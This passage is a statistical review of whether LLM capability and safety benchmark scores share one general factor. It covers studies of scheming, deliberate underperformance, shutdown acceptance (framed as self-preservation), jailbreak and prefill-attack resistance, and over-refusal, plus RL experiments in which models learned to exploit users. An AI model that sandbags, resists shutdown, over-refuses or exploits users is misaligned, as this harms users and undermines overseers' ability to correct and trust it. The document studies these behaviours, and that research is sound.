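The number of parameters is n, and w_k is how strongly size affects capability k. The capabilities determine the task scores, with separate error for each task. A model can therefore be more or less capable than its size predicts.

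Kearns's results suggest that the logit transformation removed the dominant factor, which was mostly a proxy for size. With transformed scores, the three largest factors explained almost the same shares of the variance whether or not the model included size. Kearns, however, presents including size in the model as a way to remove the dominant factor.

Kearns held out each of the 19 reasoning tasks in turn and estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a prediction on the 80% of language models that scored lowest on the held-out task and tested it on the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model had a lower error than size alone on all 19 tasks. Its advantage over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of that advantage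 came from a single task. All the tasks belong to one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so the test doesn't show how well the capabilities predict scores on an unrelated benchmark.

### Studies of 2026 models

Two studies used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests current models under uniform conditions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

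In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of 12 benchmarks. Four of them test economically useful work, such as professional tasks and the use of software tools. Only 96 entries had scores on all 12, and some were the same model at different reasoning settings. The first component explained 79% of the variance. Parallel analysis again kept one factor, because the second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57 set using random data.

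Zhu then held out each economic benchmark and predicted it from the other 11. Their average explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero. Three factors also predicted seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks better than the average did. The average did better with tree-based prediction methods, but those were less accurate overall. The factors beyond the first probably contain some useful structure, even though parallel analysis did not keep them.

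*CogBattery* (2026) moved further from standard benchmarks by giving 54 models cognitive tasks for which human results exist. The first component explained only 39% of the variance. Parallel analysis kept two dimensions, but kept one when it was run on 12 key scores instead.

### Why the factor counts differ

| Study | Models | Metrics | Rule | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
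| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Variance explained and prediction | 3 components |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalue above one, 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
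| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

The studies differ more in how many factors they report than in their data. Burnell and colleagues report that their largest factor explained 33% of the variance, compared with 79% in Zhu's data, but that was after rotation had divided the shared variance among three factors. Their tasks had a mean correlation of 0.56, so the first component before rotation must have explained at least 58%.

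The choice of metrics affects how much variance the first dimension explains and how many other dimensions appear. Epoch AI's data included video, computer use and games, and the first component explained about half of the variance. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it. Splitting a benchmark into parts can also reveal more factors. Kearns found five factors within BIG-Bench Hard, but an analysis that uses only the benchmark's total score can't find them.

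The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on which models are included. On the same leaderboard benchmarks, this share was much larger among versions of some base models than among versions of others.

The number of smaller factors an analyst reports depends on the extraction rule. Parallel analysis can miss smaller factors when the first is strong, which may be why it kept only one in Ilić and Gignac's data. Some of the eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found may come from the eigenvalue-above-one rule, which usually keeps too many. The number of factors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the extraction rule and which metrics were analyzed.

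### Ability, size or time

The first dimension might be a general ability, a stand-in for model size, or the field's progress over time. Several researchers removed the part of each score that size or release date predicts and then repeated the analysis:

| Study | What they removed | First dimension before | First dimension after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | 74.5% of shared variance | 59.6% of shared variance |
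| Kearns | Model size | 62% | 49% |
| *CogBattery* | Model size | 39% | 27% |

The first dimension shrank each time but remained large. Zhu's estimate of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points.

Model size explains part of the first dimension. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, so size predicts 29% of its variance. The gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters. In *CogBattery*, the first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of size, which predicts 64% of its variance. Size can't be the whole explanation, because model families in Ruan and colleagues' data reached different capability levels with the same compute, and Kearns could predict scores on held-out tasks much better from scores on other tasks than from size.

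Release date is also only a partial explanation. It predicted about half of the variance in Zhu's first factor. Krakauer found that a linear time trend explained 47% to 72% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. After Krakauer removed the trend, the benchmarks still had a mean correlation of 0.71, so models that did better than expected for their date on one test usually did so on the others.

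Zhu notes that removing the effect of release date also removes real improvement. The adjusted scores are useful for comparing models released at about the same time, but they don't isolate ability from other factors.

Developers' effort could also explain what remains after the adjustment. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs every task, with a "contingent" world, in which developers work separately to improve each ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, because well-funded developers could raise every score separately.

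Some evidence suggests that transfer is limited. Among Burnell and colleagues' models, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated at 0.44 with reasoning but −0.50 with language modelling. Fine-tuning in Jin and colleagues' experiment also improved instruction following much more than mathematics. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world and suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained for. However, outsiders rarely know what the training data contain.

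A single ability could therefore account for part of the first dimension, but these studies don't establish that it does. They show that one number summarizes benchmark results well for many purposes, and that dimensions explaining less of the variation can improve predictions for particular tasks.

### What carries over to safety metrics

A large first component among safety metrics would be unsurprising, because capability benchmarks produce one even when model size and release date explain much of it. Safety researchers can reuse the adjustments for size and date, as well as Zhu's prediction test. For each held-out safety metric, they would compare predictions from the average of the other metrics, from several factors, and from capability and release date alone. They should keep all of a developer's models together in either the training set or the test set.

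Safety metrics may not correlate as strongly as capability tests do, especially if they are less reliable. Ilić and Gignac suggest that their capability tests correlated more strongly than human ability tests do partly because of their high reliability, which had a median of 0.97.

The larger difference is that developers try to raise nearly every capability score, which by itself raises the correlations between them. Some safety goals, however, conflict with each other, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Developers may also limit what a model knows about biological weapons, although they want it to know more about almost everything else.

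A positive correlation can hide such a conflict. Suppose that two scores depend on a developer's overall safety effort and on how cautious its model is:

harmful requests refused = effort + caution

harmless requests answered = effort − caution

If effort and caution are independent, and the variance of effort is three times that of caution, the two scores correlate at (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. An analyst could easily read that correlation as a sign of general alignment, but raising only caution would improve the first score and worsen the second by the same amount.

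## What analyses of safety benchmarks have found

Far fewer researchers have factor-analyzed safety scores than capability scores, and the two most direct attempts disagree. In February 2026, Petrova and Burden reported that 37 behaviours share one general alignment factor, but in August *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reported that no single ability could summarize eight safety benchmarks.

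### One factor among 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden's scenarios put a model under pressure in a simulated conversation, often over several turns. In one, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model objects, the user cites experience at a startup accelerator. A Claude model then scores the conversation from 1 to 5.

Of the 666 correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, with a mean of 0.540. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. Cronbach's alpha was 0.978. In parallel analysis, only the first eigenvalue (22.28) exceeded the threshold from random data (5.34). The researchers argue that because these indicators agree, the structure is probably robust despite the small sample.

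The indicators agree largely because they all follow from the mean correlation. As calculated earlier, that correlation is enough to produce the reported alpha and a first component that explains at least 55% of the variance. This minimum corresponds to an eigenvalue of 20.4, so the first component was also certain to pass parallel analysis.

The only other evidence for a single factor is that the second eigenvalue, about 2.9, did not pass parallel analysis. In a table of 37 metrics and 24 models, it would have to exceed roughly 4 to stand out from chance. However, parallel analysis would usually miss a second factor if two equally large factors correlated at 0.8 and produced the same mean correlation, because the second eigenvalue would be only about 2.6 in a very large sample and somewhat higher in a small one.

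The loadings on the first component vary widely between and within the study's six categories:

| Category | Behaviours | Mean loading | Lowest loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-manipulation | 8 | 0.91 | Putting users before commercial interests, 0.80 |
| Scheming | 8 | 0.79 | Avoiding bias towards itself, 0.50 |
| Safety | 5 | 0.77 | Using tools safely, 0.58 |
| Honesty | 8 | 0.69 | Not underperforming on purpose, 0.23 |
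| Robustness | 3 | 0.57 | Following the right instructions first, 0.43 |
| Corrigibility | 5 | 0.55 | Accepting shutdown, −0.11 |

Some low loadings probably come from ceiling effects, since nearly every model did well on the test for deliberate underperformance. Scores for resisting prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's answer, ranged from 1.80 to 4.76, so ceiling effects don't explain that behaviour's loading of 0.49. The first component accounts for only 24% of the variance in those scores, so tests of a few high-loading behaviours could not replace this one.

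Petrova and Burden treat the negative loading for shutdown, which they call self-preservation, as a possible tension with general alignment. But the loading is −0.113 across 24 models, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.30, so it could easily have arisen by chance if the true correlation were zero. The direction is also unclear, because the paper associates general alignment with less self-preservation, yet its rubric gives a 5 to answers that support a kill switch. Unless the researchers reversed that scale, a negative loading means that generally better-behaved models were slightly worse at accepting shutdown.

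### What else could produce that factor

The factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the 19 models that had both scores. Petrova and Burden conclude that capability explains about 52% of the factor's variance. With 19 independent models, the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.39 to 0.88, so the share could be from 16% to 78%.

They did not repeat the analysis after removing capability, but we can estimate the result. If capability affects the behaviours only through the factor, removing it would lower the mean correlation from 0.54 to about 0.36, and the first component would still explain at least 38% of the variance. Capability is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

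Differences between developers may matter more. Three Claude models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini average 4.49 overall, while the other 19 models average 3.53. This gap accounts for 69% of the variance in overall scores. In a normal distribution, the gap between the top fifth and the rest would account for about half of the variance. Much of the factor could therefore reflect how Anthropic and OpenAI trained those five models. Repeating the analysis without them would be a simple way to check.

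The researchers checked their judge's scores against people's average ratings on 50 conversations and found a correlation of 0.84. On about 450 conversations, its scores correlated at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's. After adjusting for how generously each judge scored, the researchers found almost no bias towards Claude models.

These checks show that the judge ranks conversations sensibly, but they do not show that correlations between behaviours would hold with a different judge. The judge and the human raters also often disagreed about which criteria a response failed, and their choices scored only 0.11 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They could have given similar scores for different reasons because the judge relied on a general impression, or because the criteria were vague.

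Petrova and Burden acknowledge several of these limits, including the possibility that similar training produced the correlations. They say the structure may be unstable because there are fewer models than behaviours, and that replication with more models is essential. They also warn that AI judges may share blind spots, that scores for some behaviours are near the maximum, and that their scenarios are in English and mostly reflect Western norms.

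### Three factors among eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used existing benchmarks instead of new scenarios. The researchers collected one response from each model to each of 5,255 prompts. They estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then factor-analyzed these estimates for the 134 models with a valid score on every retained prompt.

| Factors | Variance explained | Reported fit |
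|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 |
| 2 | 69% | CFI 0.88 |
| 3 | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

An RMSEA of 0.32 is more than five times the conventional limit of 0.06. The researchers wrongly treated the 134 models as independent, but the rejection of one factor is fairly robust to this mistake. With 20 degrees of freedom, that RMSEA implies a chi-square of about 292, well above the 5% threshold of 31.4. If the models carried only as much information as 39 independent ones, as in the earlier example with families of five, chi-square would still be about 84. It would fall close to the threshold, to about 33, only if they carried as much information as 16 independent models.

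The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks that load on them:

| Factor | Benchmarks | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Refusing harmful requests and, in OR-Bench-Hard, answering harmless ones |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Avoiding common misconceptions and refusing harmful requests |
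| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Refusing harmful requests and handling health-related ones appropriately |

Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm but at only 0.01 with truthfulness. A higher-order general factor could hardly explain both correlations, because it would have to be strongly related to refusal strictness and contextual harm but almost unrelated to truthfulness. Such a factor would cover only the refusal of different kinds of harmful request.

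The evidence for refusal strictness is better than for the other two factors. Four benchmarks define it, while truthfulness and contextual harm have two each, so each of those factors does little more than describe one strong correlation. The factors' names are also uncertain. Do-Not-Answer loads on truthfulness, although it tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC share a scoring method as well as a factor. In an online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers write that they "eyeballed carefully" the loadings behind the names, which could use more validation.

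### What happens when the over-refusal test changes direction

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate with each other at 0.89, but with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal, at −0.77 and −0.67. Models that are better at refusing harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones.

The mean of those three correlations is (0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67)/3, or −0.18. If the analyst reverses OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score means refusing more harmless requests, the mean becomes 0.78. Alpha changes from a meaningless negative number to 0.91, even though the models' responses have not changed. The first component explains about 85% of the variance either way.

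Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores produces a coherent scale, but the scale measures strictness rather than safety. The reversal also made the average of all eight benchmarks easier to estimate from 25 randomly chosen prompts. The estimate's rank correlation with the full average rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than from any method tested for choosing better prompts.

### Two factors or three

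To check whether the benchmark groupings had created the factors, the researchers also fitted statistical models directly to 5,055 individual prompts, without combining each benchmark's prompts into one ability. They estimated prompt parameters from four fifths of the AI models and tested how well these parameters predicted the responses of the rest.

The third column shows the typical probability that the fitted model gave to the actual response, calculated from the published held-out likelihood. Lower BIC is better.

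| Dimensions | Gain in held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual response | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | 14,718 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | 6,794 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | 2,286 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

BIC selects two dimensions, while held-out prediction keeps improving with three and four. Both results are evidence against a single dimension, although adding a second improves the prediction of a single response only slightly. The held-out test is also easier than it looks, because a random split can put closely related models in both the training and test sets.

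The two versions of parallel analysis also disagreed, with one giving two dimensions and the other three. The researchers therefore treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion and say they can't cleanly decide between the two numbers. Even in the one-dimensional fit, OR-Bench-Hard loaded in the opposite direction (−0.64) from HarmBench (0.92) and SORRY-Bench (0.90), so the best single dimension in these data is strictness.

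### Safety and reasoning as separate abilities

*BenchMIRT* (2026), a method from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, supports the narrower claim that some safety scores share a dimension distinct from reasoning. The researchers fitted a multidimensional item response model to results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark measured. The method recovered two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, every time they ran the analysis.

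The table shows how some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension. The signs of the published safety scale are reversed here so that positive values mean safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refuses harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly resists jailbreaks | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| StrongReject | Refuses harmful requests | 0.84 | −0.16 |
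| XSTest | Refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| BBQ | Avoids social stereotypes | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| WMDP | Doesn't supply dangerous knowledge | −0.21 | −0.89 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answers knowledge questions correctly | 0.21 | 0.97 |

Capability can't explain why the jailbreak and harmful-request tests agree so closely, because most of them correlate only weakly with reasoning. But the safety dimension is narrower than its name suggests. Six of the ten safety benchmarks test jailbreaks or harmful requests, and all six correlate with that dimension at 0.84 or more. Scores on the bias and dangerous-knowledge benchmarks mostly track reasoning, with one rising and the other falling as reasoning improves.

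In Ai2's analysis, success on WildJailbreak's over-refusal test, the 250 harmless prompts among its 2,250, related more to general reasoning than to safety, whereas in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, over-refusal was the opposite end of the refusal factor. Ai2 cautions that the dimensions depend on the benchmarks, and that all the models in the analysis came out by March 2025.

### One dimension within one benchmark

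*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found one dominant dimension within MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The prompts cover 18 kinds of harm, including theft, weapons and self-harm. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on 61 model configurations and used GPT-5.2 to judge the responses.

The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above the ratio of 3 that the researchers required. The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure (KMO), which indicates whether a table is suitable for factor analysis, was 0.942 out of 1. The researchers concluded that models refuse different kinds of harmful requests mainly through a shared mechanism instead of separate "safety circuits" for each topic.

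Neither statistic can establish even that there is one factor. Suppose a table has many metrics, divided equally between two factors that correlate at φ, with equal loadings. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is then approximately:

(1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

A ratio of 7.37 could therefore come from two factors that correlate at 0.76. Two factors that correlate at only 0.5 would meet the required ratio of 3. On XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.31, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.54. The researchers call that result borderline.

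KMO compares the correlations between metrics with the correlations that remain after controlling for all the other metrics. It is high whenever several metrics share each factor, regardless of the number of factors. In the earlier example of twenty metrics in two unrelated blocks, KMO would be 0.97, higher than in MultiJail.

The correlations left over after fitting one dimension are better evidence. They averaged only 0.027 between prompts about the same kind of harm and 0.004 between prompts about different kinds. This suggests that one dimension describes refusal across harm topics reasonably well, at least among the models in the study.

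The 61 configurations come from only 16 base models, most of them run at four settings that control the randomness of their answers. Different settings of one model had almost identical estimated abilities, so the effective sample size is at most about 16. The models also come from only five developers. Configurations from four of the developers gave unsafe responses 2.3% to 11.8% of the time, but some of xAI's Grok configurations reached 28.1%. A single safeguard that some Grok models lacked could account for much of the dominant dimension. Zhang and colleagues repeated several other analyses on the 16 base models but did not report the factor analysis for them.

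Even a perfect fit of the one-factor model would not establish a shared mechanism. Refusal rates for different harms could rise and fall together across developers, as in the earlier example of safety budgets, if every model had a separate circuit for each harm.

Evidence about mechanisms has to come from studying models' internals. Zhang and colleagues cite such evidence, including work by Andy Arditi and colleagues suggesting that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal, and studies that found additional directions. This research may well support a shared mechanism for refusal, but the MultiJail correlations add little evidence for one.

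### When one dimension is an assumption

Spagliardi and colleagues also estimated a single latent ability for each AI model on each benchmark, but they assumed one dimension without testing it. The estimated abilities closely match raw pass rates, but this isn't evidence for one dimension, because a one-dimensional statistical model fitted to a mixture of behaviours can also rank AI models much as their average scores do.

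They did not extend the assumption across benchmarks. The capability-testing method they adapted checks whether a score on one benchmark predicts scores on others. They considered this check unsuitable for safety because they saw safety benchmarks as targeting different harms rather than one underlying competence. This is a judgement about the tests' content, not statistical evidence against a general factor.

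### Little correlation once capability matters less

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reanalyzed Ren and colleagues' data on nine benchmarks that correlated only weakly with capability. Three tested jailbreaks, three tested bias, and the other three tested sycophancy, harmful choices in text games, and calibration. Only the three jailbreak benchmarks clearly correlated with one another.

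Choosing benchmarks that barely track capability removes one reason for them to correlate. If general alignment also linked the scores, some broad correlation should have remained, but correlations remained only among a narrow group of similar tests. The analysis did not correct for reliability, so unreliable benchmarks could have hidden a weak general factor.

The same study tested whether the benchmarks predict behaviour after further training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train 11 chat models in three simulated settings, where some users rewarded harmful or one-sided answers. They then compared each model's tendency to exploit those users with its original safety scores. The table gives the rank correlations. On the three benchmarks, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that models with higher scores exploited users less.

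| Original measure | Therapy | Personal advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sycophancy | 0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Treating groups alike | −0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Model size | −0.84 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Only three of the 21 correlations between safety benchmarks and exploitation were statistically significant, and two of those three had opposite signs. Larger models were safer in the therapy setting and less safe in the other two. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that how well a benchmark predicts this kind of harm depends on the setting. A general safety score would be hard to use here, but the results come from 11 models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

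### Why the studies disagree

The choice of metrics explains much of the disagreement. Petrova and Burden included many closely related behaviours, such as deception, strategic deception and resistance to deception. Honesty and non-manipulation account for 16 of their 37 metrics. Deception correlates at 0.932 with strategic deception and at 0.925 with resisting manipulation. Merging such behaviours before the analysis would reduce this group's weight and show how general the factor is.

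The two sets of metrics also overlap little. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* has no tests of scheming, shutdown or manipulation. Petrova and Burden have no separate test of over-refusal, although their rubric does ask for helpful answers. A model that refuses too readily could therefore score well on many of the behaviours they measure, and no separate metric would show that it over-refuses.

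Over-refusal can't explain why one study found more factors, because OR-Bench-Hard loads negatively on the refusal factor and so doesn't require a factor of its own. The negative loading does change the interpretation of that factor from safety to strictness. The benchmarks for truthfulness and contextual harm are the ones that don't fit the one-factor model.

The results conflict most on honesty. In Petrova and Burden's data, honesty and rejecting malicious system prompts each load at 0.87 on the same factor, which implies a correlation of about 0.76. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a correlation of 0.76 among 24 independent models has a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.89. Even with nine independent models, the interval would be about 0.19 to 0.95, which still excludes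 zero.

A more likely explanation is that the tests measure different things, since a model can know the facts and still give in to pressure to be dishonest. Petrova and Burden tested whether a model stays honest under pressure from a user. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Ren and colleagues found that its scores closely track capability.

Grading could have widened the gap between the two studies. One judge scored all of Petrova and Burden's behaviours, so a consistent preference for some models' writing style could have raised the correlations between behaviours. An impression of one conversation would not have carried over in this way, because each behaviour has its own scenarios. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used the grading method that each benchmark prescribes, including text matching, trained classifiers and AI judges. Differences between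 those methods could have weakened real correlations.

The range of model sizes probably matters less, because *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covered models from about one billion to about a trillion parameters, and a wider range usually strengthens a general factor. The mix of models may matter more, since the paper's full list has only six Claude models, and three of those lacked data for the cross-benchmark analysis. The sample therefore had little of the contrast that dominates Petrova and Burden's scores, between a few heavily safety-trained models and the rest.

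Sample size affects how much each result can rule out. With 24 related models, Petrova and Burden could show that most behaviours correlate, but not that one factor fits better than two highly correlated ones. The larger study could reject a single factor for its own benchmarks, but not for the 37 behaviours that Petrova and Burden tested.

### Which tests each study ran

No study in the table below ran more than a few of the checks needed to support a one-factor claim. "No" means the study reports no such test of its factor structure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* adjusted for capability and resampled whole developers, but only for correlations between pairs of benchmarks.

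| Study | Factor count | Rival structures | Capability control | Family dependence | Grader control | Tetrads | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | One, by parallel analysis | No | Correlated capability with the factor but did not remove it | No | Compared three judges, but factor-analyzed one judge's scores | No | No |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | Two or three, by parallel analysis and fit | One to four factors | No | No | Several scoring methods, but only one per benchmark | No | No |
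| Ai2 | Two, of which one is safety | No | Estimated reasoning as a separate dimension | No | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | One, by eigenvalue ratio | No | No | Only in other analyses | Compared three judges, but factor-analyzed one judge's scores | No | No |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | Assumed one per benchmark | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | None, correlations only | No | Chose benchmarks with weak links to capability | No | No | No | Trained 11 models, but did not compare shifts with loadings |

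Other researchers could fill some of the gaps without rerunning any models. Petrova and Burden released their scores, and the data from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* are also public. With both datasets, researchers could compute tetrads, leave out one developer at a time and remove the effect of capability.
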